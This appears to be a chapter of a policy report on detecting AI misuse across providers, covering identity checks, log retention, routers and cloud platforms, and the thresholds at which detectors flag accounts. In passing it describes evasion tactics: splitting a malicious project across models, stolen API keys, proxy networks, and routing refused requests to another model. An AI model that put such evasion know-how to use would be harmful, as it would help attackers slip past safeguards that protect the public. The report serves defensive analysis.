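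The stolen-key cases are good evidence that sign-up checks are not enough. But neither Anthropic nor Google reports whether the owners of the keys had passed an identity check, so the cases do not show how often criminals take over accounts with the newer protections. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes. One actor attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in search of an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to reach it failed.

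### Privacy, anonymity and missing documents

Identity checks create a new collection of sensitive data. If it leaks, people can't change their face or date of birth as they would a password. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents. Anthropic keeps documents and selfies out of its own systems by leaving them with another company, Persona, but this moves the risk to Persona.

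People also have honest reasons to use a chatbot without giving their name. They may want to ask about an illness, an abusive partner or an employer's crimes. An AI provider can already read such questions, but a verified identity would make it easier to link those questions to a person after a leak or a court order.

Others can't pass the check. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper documents, which may be all someone has after losing a passport. A developer wrote in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese had not matched an account in English, and that the system then wouldn't let them try again with a passport.

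According to OpenAI's instructions, staff cannot manually override a verification result. There seems to have been some flexibility in practice, since one user in *Organization could not be verified* reported that OpenAI had reset a failed attempt. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue members and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

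From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It found that illegal posts had not fallen meaningfully, that users had moved to foreign websites, and that people without a Korean resident number could not take part. The court also considered the risk of data theft. A year earlier, hackers had stolen the details of about 35 million users of the Nate portal and the Cyworld social network.

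The judgment is a weak legal precedent because the Korean rule restricted public speech by law, while an AI provider that asks for a passport is usually applying its own policy to private conversations. But the movement to foreign websites is a useful practical warning. After Anthropic introduced its checks, The Free Press Journal reported that some customers were cancelling subscriptions or switching to rivals that did not ask for identity documents in ordinary use, and people with harmful plans can switch just as easily.

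### Limiting checks to the riskiest capabilities

Providers can reduce these drawbacks by asking for documents only when a customer wants an unusually dangerous capability. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* opposes broad know-your-customer duties because they could discourage speech and innovation and expose private data, but accepts that checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems. Trusted-access programmes already follow this approach. The thousands of security workers OpenAI has verified are a tiny share of its users, and anyone who does not want to show a passport can still use the standard models.

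The difficulty is defining the risky category. Cato argues that regulators would struggle to separate dangerous from routine cybersecurity work, and that firms might avoid the field if every cybersecurity task brought extra scrutiny. Cato would first try higher penalties, more resources for law enforcement and better security practices. These measures may well reduce harm, but they wouldn't help two providers discover that they serve the same attacker.

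Checking identity only for restricted capabilities does not help much with that either. Translating an email, writing a dating profile and making a portrait require no restricted capability, so the people behind many known scams would never have had to show an identity document. If providers verified everyone to catch them, millions of innocent people would bear the burden, and a careful offender could still use a stolen account.

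Even if a provider checked only suspicious users, most of the people affected would be innocent. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate users, so a provider with a million users would ask about 10,000 innocent people for identification. Under the rule in Anthropic's September report, those who could not provide it would lose their accounts. OpenAI is more lenient with optional features, and lets people who fail verification keep whatever access they already had.

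## Keeping logs long enough to reconstruct a campaign

Log retention, meaning how long a provider keeps prompts, outputs and account records, limits how much of a campaign anyone can reconstruct. Even a provider that has verified a customer's name needs the prompts to find out what the customer did. Another company's warning may arrive weeks or months after the customer sent those prompts, and the provider may have deleted them by then.

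### The Mexican break-in under a 30-day limit

The Mexican break-in ran from late December to mid-February, and Gambit published its first account on 24 February 2026. Suppose the break-in lasted 50 days, from 28 December to 15 February, and that a provider that deletes prompts after 30 days first learned of it from Gambit's post.

On 24 February, this provider would have no logs from before 25 January, except for any conversations its own systems had flagged earlier. It would have lost the rest of the first 28 days of the campaign and kept the last 22. The lost logs would probably include the attacker's first attempts to get in, which investigators need in order to find out how the attack began and whether it had other targets.

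The provider would lose another day of records with each day of delay. It would have none left after 17 March, so Gambit's technical report of 10 April would have come too late.

| Retention period | Days of the attack still on record on 24 February | On 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22 of 50 | 0 |
| 55 days | 47 | 2 |
| 90 days | 50 | 37 |
| 180 days | 50 | 50 |

Deleting logs weakens the evidence in the same way as splitting a project between companies. If the ten independent steps in the earlier example had taken place five days apart, starting on 28 December, only four would still be on record on 24 February. The probability that the user was malicious would fall from 37% to about 0.08%. A reliable tip can compensate by singling out the account, but it can't restore the missing prompts.

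Providers normally keep account and billing details longer than prompts, so an old tip may still help identify a customer. When Anthropic published the dating-app studio's April IP address in September, a provider that kept logs for 30 days might have found an account that had used the address, but not that account's prompts from April.

### How long providers keep prompts

Some retention periods are maximums and others are minimums. OpenAI keeps API logs for "up to 30 days", so it could delete them sooner without breaking its terms. Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, for at least 30 days. A company that needs to warn another provider before its logs are deleted can rely only on a minimum to work out how long it has.

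Anthropic's descriptions of how long it keeps data from its other models are inconsistent. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a limit of 30 days for API prompts and answers. But *API and data retention*, the company's developer documentation, states that Anthropic does not keep conversation content by default, except for Covered Models. If the developer documentation is correct, an investigator following up a tip about an older model might find no text, even the next day.

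The table combines these terms with those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts. The entries for consumer ChatGPT, Google and Microsoft, and for Bedrock's default, are based on the companies' 2025 terms, which may have changed.

| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Exceptions and flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer (2025) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons |
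| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if necessary to protect OpenAI or others |
| OpenAI API with ZDR | None | Possible child abuse images, for manual review |
| Claude, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days, or none by default | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| Claude API with ZDR | None | Text up to 2 years |
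| Claude Covered Models | At least 30 days | Longer for a safety investigation or legal duty |
| Gemini app, consumer (2025) | 18 months by default, adjustable by the user | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen the chat |
| Gemini API, paid (2025) | 55 days | Longer if the law requires it |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI (2025) | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | No routine storage for approved customers |
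| Amazon Bedrock | None by default (2025) | 30 days for Claude Covered Models |

Consumer chats can last much longer than API logs because people want to return to old conversations. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, the company may also keep copies for up to five years. It removes identifying details first, so those copies would be of little use for tracing a named suspect.

Keeping flagged content longer helps cross-provider investigations less than it might appear, because it preserves conversations that a classifier already found suspicious. A tip from another company is most useful for identifying conversations that had looked ordinary, and the provider deletes those on the normal schedule.

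A business customer may have better records than the provider. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a compliance service for organisations that keeps transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines for six years by default. If someone misused an employee's account, the employer could search those transcripts long after an API log had expired. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also choose how long to keep chats, with a minimum of 30 days, but Anthropic warns that nobody can recover the data after that.

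### Zero data retention for the strongest models

Zero data retention (ZDR) leaves investigators the least data. Customers need the provider's approval to use it. It has never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. An anonymous fraudster cannot simply switch it on, but a thief who steals a ZDR customer's credentials may benefit from it.

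On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) as a standard option for its strongest models. Businesses must now accept 30 days of retention to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since extended the rule to four newer models, most recently on 9 November. A business can turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the rest. On Bedrock, AWS blocks requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the customer has turned on a setting for sharing data with the model provider.

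In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes Anthropic's prediction that its data retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many businesses understood the security reasons but had difficulty using models that came with data retention, because they would have had to notify their own customers and change contracts. In September the company began offering eligible businesses temporary zero data retention for the affected models while it prepared another system.

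That system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in late November. It still requires 30 days of storage, but the business can keep the text in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Metz reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, occasionally scans the stored text for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds a suspicious pattern, both the business and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic cannot open the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that the alert file for the business's security team contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look them up in its own storage.

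OpenAI still offers zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models, but its API terms let it withdraw the option from a customer for a specific model after giving written notice. It can then keep the customer's text in encrypted logs that employees may not read unless the law requires it. It can instead keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and let employees read them, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

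Anthropic's partial retreat shows how hard it is for one company to keep more than its competitors. Its largest customers had enough bargaining power to get the storage moved, and they could have taken their business elsewhere. Two providers that want to reconstruct a campaign together also need records from the same weeks, so the one that deletes sooner limits what both can learn.

### How long European law allows

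Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, a principle known as storage limitation. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so a provider that keeps prompts to detect misuse must be able to explain why it needs, for example, 30 days rather than 10 or 90.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such an explanation. Anthropic argues that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the company does not claim that 30 days is the necessary period, or disclose how much time its monitoring covers when it examines traffic.

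A provider could decide how long to keep logs by checking, in its past cases, how old the relevant prompts were when each tip arrived. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 days of logs would have covered 40 of 100 campaigns completely, 60 days would have covered 65, and 90 days would have covered 75. The first 30-day extension would fully cover 25 more campaigns, but the second would add only 10 for the same amount of extra storage. A regulator could reasonably ask a provider for its real figures.

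The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled against laws that require companies to keep communications records on everyone. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to serious crime, and did not adequately limit access to the records. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court held that national laws may not require general retention of such records to fight crime either, but it allowed targeted retention to fight serious crime.

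A short retention period can still be unlawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the CJEU rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten. It held that even a few weeks of records can reveal a great deal about someone's private life.

These judgments concern duties that governments impose, so they do not prohibit an AI provider from choosing to keep its own logs. They also rest partly on rules for electronic communications services, which chatbots probably are not. But they would be a serious obstacle to a law requiring every AI provider to keep all prompts for six months. Prompts contain what people said, and the court in *Digital Rights Ireland* noted in the directive's favour that the records it covered did not.

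In another 2023 case about SCHUFA, the CJEU also limited how long a private company can keep data. It held that the credit agency could not keep information about people's release from their debts for longer than the public insolvency register, which deleted it after six months. SCHUFA had kept it for three years. No comparable register exists for prompts, so the judgment does not set a specific retention limit for AI providers. But it shows that a person's interest in a fresh start can outweigh a company's commercial interest in old data, and a customer wrongly flagged as a criminal could make a similar argument against a score kept for seven years.

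### The New York Times case

A provider that stores prompts for safety may also have to provide them as evidence in a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The publishers wanted evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

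The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without ZDR, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI objected that it broke the company's privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but the district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September, though it had to keep those it had already saved.

In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld this in January 2026. OpenAI had drawn the sample from conversations dated between December 2022 and November 2024, so they were older than the preservation order and existed because OpenAI had kept them in the ordinary course of business.

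OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the chats it disclosed, and the court restricted who could see them. The case is therefore weak evidence that keeping logs longer leads to public exposure, but much better evidence that a provider cannot guarantee that logs will be used for only one purpose. If OpenAI had kept API logs for 180 days to catch criminals, the publishers could have asked for those too, and OpenAI's stated purpose would not have bound the court.

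### Scores and summaries

A provider could delete the text of each conversation on schedule but keep a smaller record of it. For some customers with zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. A classifier score takes up little space and does not contain a customer's trade secrets.

In the Mexican case, dated scores could have shown whether the Claude account drew repeated warnings during the 28 days whose records a 30-day limit would have deleted. An investigator could have seen when the activity began, but not the commands. Scores would have been less useful at OpenAI, where the attacker mainly asked the model to analyze data from servers. A classifier would probably have scored many of those requests as harmless, and low scores would have added nothing to the tip.

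A written summary would preserve more. Once Gambit's account appeared, investigators could have recognised the importance of a line saying that the user had asked for reports on data from a government server. But a provider that summarises every conversation builds a compact history of each customer, which may be easier to search and misuse than the original text. Once the original was deleted, investigators also could not check the summary against it or recover details the summary left out, such as the name of the attacker's program.

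### Sealed logs

Sealed storage keeps the full text but prevents anyone from reading it until a stated condition is met. Anthropic's rule for Covered Models is a partial example. According to Anthropic, no employee can read the retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

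If a provider had sealed the Mexican attacker's conversations for 90 days and accepted a credible outside report as a reason to open them, it would have had all 50 days of them on 24 February and still had the last 37 days on 10 April. But the provider would also be storing everyone else's text for 90 days, and a court could order it to open the logs if it held the keys.

Customer-held keys reduce that risk, but they depend on the customer being honest. A bank has good reason to open its logs and help if a thief has used its credentials, but a customer who is the attacker controls the evidence against itself. Anthropic and OpenAI offer customer-held storage only to eligible businesses. That should exclude most criminals, but not a dishonest employee with access to the storage or a front company that passes the checks.

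When a provider cannot reread a customer's conversations, its alerts about that customer come from automated scans of its own traffic. If another company supplied the missing context, the provider would have to ask the customer to reread the conversations. OpenAI lets customers share relevant text to support an investigation, but they can decline.

An independent body could instead hold part of the key, so that neither the provider nor the customer acting alone could open the logs or block access to them. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware, could also let software examine the text without showing it to the company that runs the machine. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such tools can support strong safeguards without routine human access. The talk also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining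 challenges. Appeals are especially difficult if nobody at the provider can read the conversation that led to a ban.

### Freezing one account

A freeze request asks a provider to stop deleting one account's records while someone decides whether to pursue the case. Under the US Stored Communications Act, the government can already require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90, while it seeks a warrant or other legal process. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its member countries to have a similar power. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the CJEU accepted that governments may order such freezes to fight serious crime, subject to safeguards.

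An AI company has no such power over a competitor, so a freeze between providers would be voluntary. The request would reveal that the sender suspected the account holder, so the sender would need a lawful basis for that disclosure. But the sender would not have to share any prompts, and the recipient would not have to read any. A freeze therefore suits suspicions too weak to justify a ban or an exchange of transcripts.

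| Design, if the tip arrives on 24 February | 28 December to 24 January | 25 January to 15 February | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day deletion | Flagged text only | Full text, disappearing day by day | 30 days of text |
| Scores kept for 90 days | Dates and scores | Dates, scores and remaining text | 90 days of scores as well |
| Summaries kept for 90 days | An outline of the work | An outline and remaining text | 90 days of summaries as well |
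| Sealed logs kept for 90 days | Full text, if the tip meets the condition | Full text, if the tip meets the condition | 90 days of text, unread by default |
| Freeze on request | Flagged text only | Full text until the freeze ends | 30 days of text |

A freeze on 24 February would not have recovered logs the provider had already deleted, but it would have preserved the remaining 22 days while investigators worked. A request on 1 February that also covered new activity would have saved everything from 2 January onwards, losing only the first five days.

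Such a channel would need limits, because companies could easily send requests on flimsy grounds, causing the provider to keep innocent people's chats for longer than it had promised. Each freeze could end automatically after, say, 30 days unless the sender supplied evidence, and an auditor could count how many freezes led to a confirmed case. A freeze also preserves records only for accounts the sender can name. If the attacker had used a second account under another email address, the provider would have kept deleting that account's records every day.

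## Model routers and cloud platforms as monitoring points

A freeze request is useful only if one company can identify the account at the other. Model routers and multi-model cloud platforms could link a customer's use of several developers' models themselves, because all of those requests pass through their systems. A model router such as OpenRouter forwards requests to many companies' models through one account. A multi-model cloud platform runs models from several developers in a cloud company's data centres. Examples are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI.

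In May 2026 OpenRouter announced that its weekly traffic had grown from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in six months, and that more than 8 million developers were using over 400 models through it. Menlo Ventures, in *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year*, estimates that OpenRouter's traffic is 20–40% of OpenAI's and probably more than half of Microsoft Foundry's. Menlo has invested in OpenRouter, and it probably had to guess at the other companies' totals, since its ranges are wide. Token counts also don't show how many people use a service, because one programming agent can use far more tokens than a person chatting.

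### One request by two routes

Suppose a user of a small company's writing app asks it to translate an email into French. If the company uses OpenRouter, the app sends the email there with the company's API key and the name of a model. OpenRouter picks a host that runs the model and meets the company's privacy settings, then forwards the email. The translation returns to the app through OpenRouter. OpenRouter is the host's paying customer unless the company has supplied its own key for that host.

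If the company uses Bedrock, the app sends the email to Amazon under the company's AWS account. Bedrock first checks how much data storage the company has agreed to, and AWS blocks the request if the model requires more. Otherwise, Bedrock runs the model in an account owned by Amazon's own team. According to AWS's *Data protection*, model developers can't access these accounts. Anthropic therefore doesn't receive the email, even though its model translates it.

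Other clouds follow different rules, sometimes for the same model. Google requires customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their data with Anthropic. When Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, so Anthropic received the prompts even though Microsoft billed the customers.

| Who | User's identity | Prompt and output | Requests to other models |
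|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | The account holder. The app's users only through codes | Both, as they pass through | All those from the same account |
| Developer behind OpenRouter | OpenRouter, plus a hashed code if the developer requires one | Both, if it hosts the model itself | Only those to its own models |
| Amazon, running Bedrock | The AWS account holder | Both, as it runs the model | All those from the same account |
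| Developer behind Bedrock | Nobody | Neither | None |
| Google, running Vertex AI | The Google Cloud customer | Both, as it runs the model | All those from the same customer |
| Anthropic behind Vertex AI | Google's terms do not specify | Both, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Only those to its own models |

The last column shows the intermediary's advantage. In the earlier example of a ten-step project, a developer that saw five steps would put the probability of malice at 0.24%. If the user sent all ten steps through one router account, the router could in principle put it at 37% without matching identities or asking a competitor for anything, but it would have to read the prompts.

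### Many users who look like one

The intermediary can also reduce what the developer can see. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that if an app sends no codes for its users, all their requests reach the developer under one identity.

Merging users can make their unrelated requests look like a single project. In the ten-step example, a third of innocent users made each request, so a given innocent user had about a 1 in 59,000 chance of making all ten. But if an app with ten innocent users appears as one customer, there is an 84% chance that all ten requests appear in its history. A stateful monitor that treated the app as one person would keep detecting complete projects that no one was carrying out.

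End-user codes such as OpenAI's safety identifier address this problem. OpenRouter hashes the code together with other account information and never forwards the original. Vercel's gateway keeps the code unchanged when it switches to another company's model, so OpenAI and Anthropic could receive the same code for the same person.

This lets the two developers match a user without learning anyone's name, which they could not do with separate accounts at each company. They could compare lists of blocked codes and ask the app's owner about any that appeared on both. But Amazon runs the models on Bedrock, so the code for those would go to Amazon. OpenRouter does not specify whether two developers receive the same hash for one user.

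The codes are reliable only if whoever runs the app is honest, because that person chooses them and could invent a new user for every request. They also trigger action in only some cases of misuse. OpenAI's documentation currently mentions restrictions on identifiers linked to risky biological or chemical activity, which would not cover a phishing campaign. OpenRouter lets organisations register their users' codes in advance, but marking a code inactive does not block that user's requests.

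### What the intermediaries keep

| Platform and model | Text it stores | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | None by default, with exceptions for abuse | Reviewers, for suspected child abuse material |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Everything, up to 30 days | Amazon staff, if a classifier flags it |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems |
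| Vertex AI, strongest Claude and GPT models | Everything, up to 30 days | Google staff, if a classifier flags it |
| Vertex AI, most Gemini models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff |
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI models (2025) | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Microsoft staff, if automated systems flag it |

Google's logs come closest to a record that spans developers. Under Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, the company stores every prompt and answer for Claude Fable and Mythos and for OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, solely to look for abuse. If someone sent half of a project to Claude Fable and half to GPT-6 Astra through Google Cloud, both halves would be in Google's logs for up to 30 days. Google does not disclose whether its software compares them. Some customers can get approval for zero data retention.

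Amazon would often have records of only part of the same project. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 but only flagged traffic to OpenAI's models, and it stores nothing for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. In a carefully divided project, the requests to the OpenAI model would look ordinary, so Amazon would delete them even though they are needed to understand the Claude Fable 5 requests it kept.

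When Amazon suspects misuse, it emails the account holder to ask what the work is for, and may suspend the account if nobody replies. Google may also ask the customer for an explanation. Asking helps because logs often cannot show whether a security tester had permission. A cloud company with a contract and a named contact is well placed to ask for proof.

OpenRouter stores less text than the cloud platforms, but it records metadata for every request, such as the number of tokens and the response time. It also sorts a small sample of prompts by subject, without linking the result to an account. Customers can choose to have their prompts stored, and get a 1% discount if they let OpenRouter use them. OpenRouter does not delete activity logs on request, so an investigator who received a late tip might still learn when an account was active.

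Metadata alone is a poor basis for suspicion. Suppose an account sends a prompt of about 800 tokens to one model, gets a 40-token reply, and seconds later sends a prompt of the same length to another model, which returns 2,000 tokens. The first model may have refused a harmful request, but it may also have given a bad answer, or the customer may be comparing models. Because people use routers to switch models easily, switching is weak evidence of misuse.

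OpenRouter's terms allow it to screen or block any input without notice, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. OpenRouter also scheduled screening of all requests for child sexual abuse material from 27 October 2026, including requests under zero data retention, so it can check text in transit without storing all of it. Its published policies do not describe a system that follows one user's requests across models to look for fraud or hacking.

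### Storm-2139

A cloud company can find misuse by looking across its customers, as Microsoft did in July 2024. It discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from several customers of its Azure OpenAI service to make images that broke its rules. That December it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It also obtained an order to seize a website the operation relied on.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and called the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and users generated the images. Many were sexual, including images of celebrities who had not consented.

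Each victim could see only the misuse of its own key, perhaps as an unexpected charge on its bill. Microsoft had records for all the affected accounts and could look for what the requests had in common. OpenAI could not have done this, because under Microsoft's terms it had no access to Azure customers' prompts.

The logs were less helpful for identifying the people responsible, since the stolen keys belonged to the victims. Microsoft sought control of the website partly to gather evidence about who was behind the operation. After the court filings became public, members of the group speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others.

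The case provides little evidence about projects divided between models, because the main allegations concern a single service and many of the images were recognisable as forbidden without any context. Microsoft linked many accounts doing the same kind of thing, but a cloud company looking for decomposition would need to link different kinds of requests from one account.

### An operator with his own interface

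Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2026 on an operator who queried both Claude and GPT-4.1 through a chat interface he ran himself. Such software can hold a separate API key for each provider and show all the answers in one window, so it works much like a router for the person using it.

If such an interface contacts each developer directly, no outside company handles both sets of requests. Anthropic and OpenAI would each see only the requests made with the key it issued, and the combined history would exist only on the operator's machine. If he rented a server for the interface, the hosting company might see encrypted connections to two AI services, but normally not the text of the requests.

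Businesses use self-run interfaces to keep conversations on their own systems or to give staff one place to work with several models, so using one is not suspicious in itself. A developer that blocked all such software would mostly block honest customers.

An intermediary may also contribute to the misuse. The biology platform that Anthropic investigated sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them, so its operator could see the requests sent to both models. A duty to monitor would have helped little unless someone else could check that the operator complied.

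### Whether intermediaries should have to monitor

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies renting out computing power should keep records, verify what customers are doing and help enforce the rules. Like the know-your-customer proposals for computing power, it mainly concerns large-scale AI development. Applying it to everyday prompts would affect many more people.

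Developers already impose some monitoring through contracts. Amazon reviews flagged Claude Fable 5 traffic because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Since 18 October 2026, Google has required OpenRouter's customers to accept that Google may keep flagged prompts to its models for up to 90 days, unless they use their own zero-retention agreement with Google. Each rule protects only one developer's models, and neither requires the intermediary to compare requests sent to different developers.

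The least intrusive improvement would be for the intermediary to compare the warnings it already receives. Under OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement*, a developer can report a violation to OpenRouter, which may then suspend the customer's access to that model. If OpenAI and Anthropic each reported a hashed user ID, OpenRouter could check whether both belonged to one account and, if so, ask the customer for an explanation, without storing any prompts. But this would work only if both developers had noticed something, which is unlikely when every step looks ordinary.

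To find those projects, a router would have to assess every prompt in transit and keep a running score for each user. OpenRouter's existing screening suggests that this is technically possible, but it would be a much larger job because the router would have to examine billions of ordinary requests for vague signs of misuse. At 25 trillion tokens a week, even a cheap classifier would be expensive to run, and OpenRouter would have no obvious way to charge for it.

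### Confidentiality and concentrated power

Privacy promises in contracts with business customers limit what an intermediary can pass on. OpenRouter's enterprise agreement treats prompts, outputs and users' IP addresses as confidential. OpenRouter generally can't disclose them to outsiders without the customer's written consent, unless the agreement permits or the law requires it. It could therefore suspend a customer for misusing GPT but be unable to warn Anthropic about that customer.

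Customers may react strongly when such a promise changes, as Amazon found in June 2026. To use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock, customers had to let Amazon share their prompts with Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that the platform had lost its neutrality and become a "passthrough". By October, Amazon's documentation described a new arrangement for Fable 5 in which Amazon reviews content itself and shares none of it with Anthropic.

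The new arrangement keeps one more company from reading customers' prompts, but it also means Anthropic has to rely on Amazon's judgment. In June AWS told customers that it might share classifier results, though not prompts, with developers. The October version no longer includes that statement. Sharing these results could help a developer recognise a customer who had also misused its model elsewhere, if the results identified the customer.

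Giving intermediaries more responsibility would also give them more power over customers and competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own models alongside those of other developers. Google promises not to train models on the prompts it logs for abuse monitoring, but outsiders have little means of checking how it uses them. The research firm Sacra, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the payments company Stripe has agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, though neither company has publicly confirmed the deal. A merged company could link a customer's payments to the times of its AI requests and the models it used.

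Mistakes by these intermediaries would also harm customers more. If OpenAI wrongly blocks a business, the business can still use Claude or Gemini. If a router closes its account, the business loses access to hundreds of models, and if a cloud company does so, the business's website and databases may also go offline. An intermediary should therefore need stronger evidence to close an account than to ask its owner a question.

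People who object to a router's monitoring can also switch to separate accounts with each developer, free routing software on their own computer, or an intermediary that keeps nothing. DuckDuckGo, the search company, offers a chat service that anonymises requests and never stores prompts. It says that, for two of the service's models, special hardware prevents even the company running them from seeing the text.

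Other intermediaries hide their customers to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed bulk copying with unrelated customers' requests. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that some unauthorised resellers use ordinary routers to reach several companies' models. In that case the reseller would be the router's customer, and the router would find the people behind it as hard to tell apart as the users of any app that sends no codes.

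Developers have some leverage over legitimate intermediaries because they can refuse to serve any that won't pass on user codes. They could require the codes only for their riskiest models and allow anonymous access to the rest. This requirement would make the codes more common among honest apps, but it wouldn't affect someone who uses stolen keys or runs an open-weight model.

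## Setting thresholds that spare legitimate users

Any company that monitors for misuse, whether a developer, a cloud company or a router, has to choose a threshold, the level of suspicion at which it flags a customer. Acting only when two providers agree protects legitimate users well only if the providers make unrelated mistakes.

### One provider's flags

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. That produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 90 legitimate accounts, or about one in 111,000.

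Most published error rates are far higher than that. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested 11 detectors on single prompts and found false-positive rates from 0% to 18.9%. The best detector overall was GPT-4, asked only to judge whether each prompt was harmful, with a rate of 1.5%. LLM Guard, the only detector with a rate of 0%, missed nearly all the harmful questions asked directly. The models in this test are now old, and the researchers had no access to the large providers' own monitors.

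A low false-flag rate per session can still add up to a high rate per account. If an innocent customer has a 0.1% chance of a false flag in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 200 sessions is about 18%. To keep that chance at 0.1%, the detector could falsely flag only about one in 200,000 innocent sessions.

### When two providers flag the same person

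Now suppose 2 million people have accounts with two such providers, and 80 of them are malicious. If the providers' errors are independent, both will flag 81% of the malicious users, or about 65 people. Each provider wrongly flags one innocent customer in a thousand, so both will wrongly flag one in a million, or about 2 people. About 97% of the people flagged by both providers are therefore malicious.

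The errors are not independent if both detectors react to the same innocent feature. A penetration tester, whom organisations pay to attack their own systems, may send both providers requests that look like an intruder's. Suppose the second provider also flags half of the roughly 2,000 shared customers whom the first wrongly flagged. About 1,000 innocent people then have two flags, and only 6% of the joint flags are correct.

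| Share of the first provider's false flags that the second repeats | Innocent people with two flags | Malicious people with two flags | Joint flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 2 | 65 | 97% |
| 1% | 20 | 65 | 76% |
| 10% | 200 | 65 | 24% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 65 | 6% |

Correlation has little effect on how many offenders both providers catch. Each flags 72 of the 80, so both flag between 64 and 72. Among innocent people, the same correlation can multiply the number flagged by both providers by 500. Of the shared customers flagged by one provider, 3.5% are offenders. If the second provider repeats half of the first's false flags, the share among customers flagged by both rises only to 6%.

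Requiring flags from two providers also changes which innocent people are flagged. Suppose both providers always flag the same 1,000 penetration testers, and each also flags 1,000 other innocent people at random. Testers then make up half of each provider's false flags but nearly all of those on the joint list, because on average fewer than one of the other innocent people would be flagged by both. Requiring agreement protects a student who once phrased a question badly, but it does not protect these testers. Shared flags are therefore weakest as evidence against people whose work is dual-use, such as penetration testers, malware analysts and virologists.

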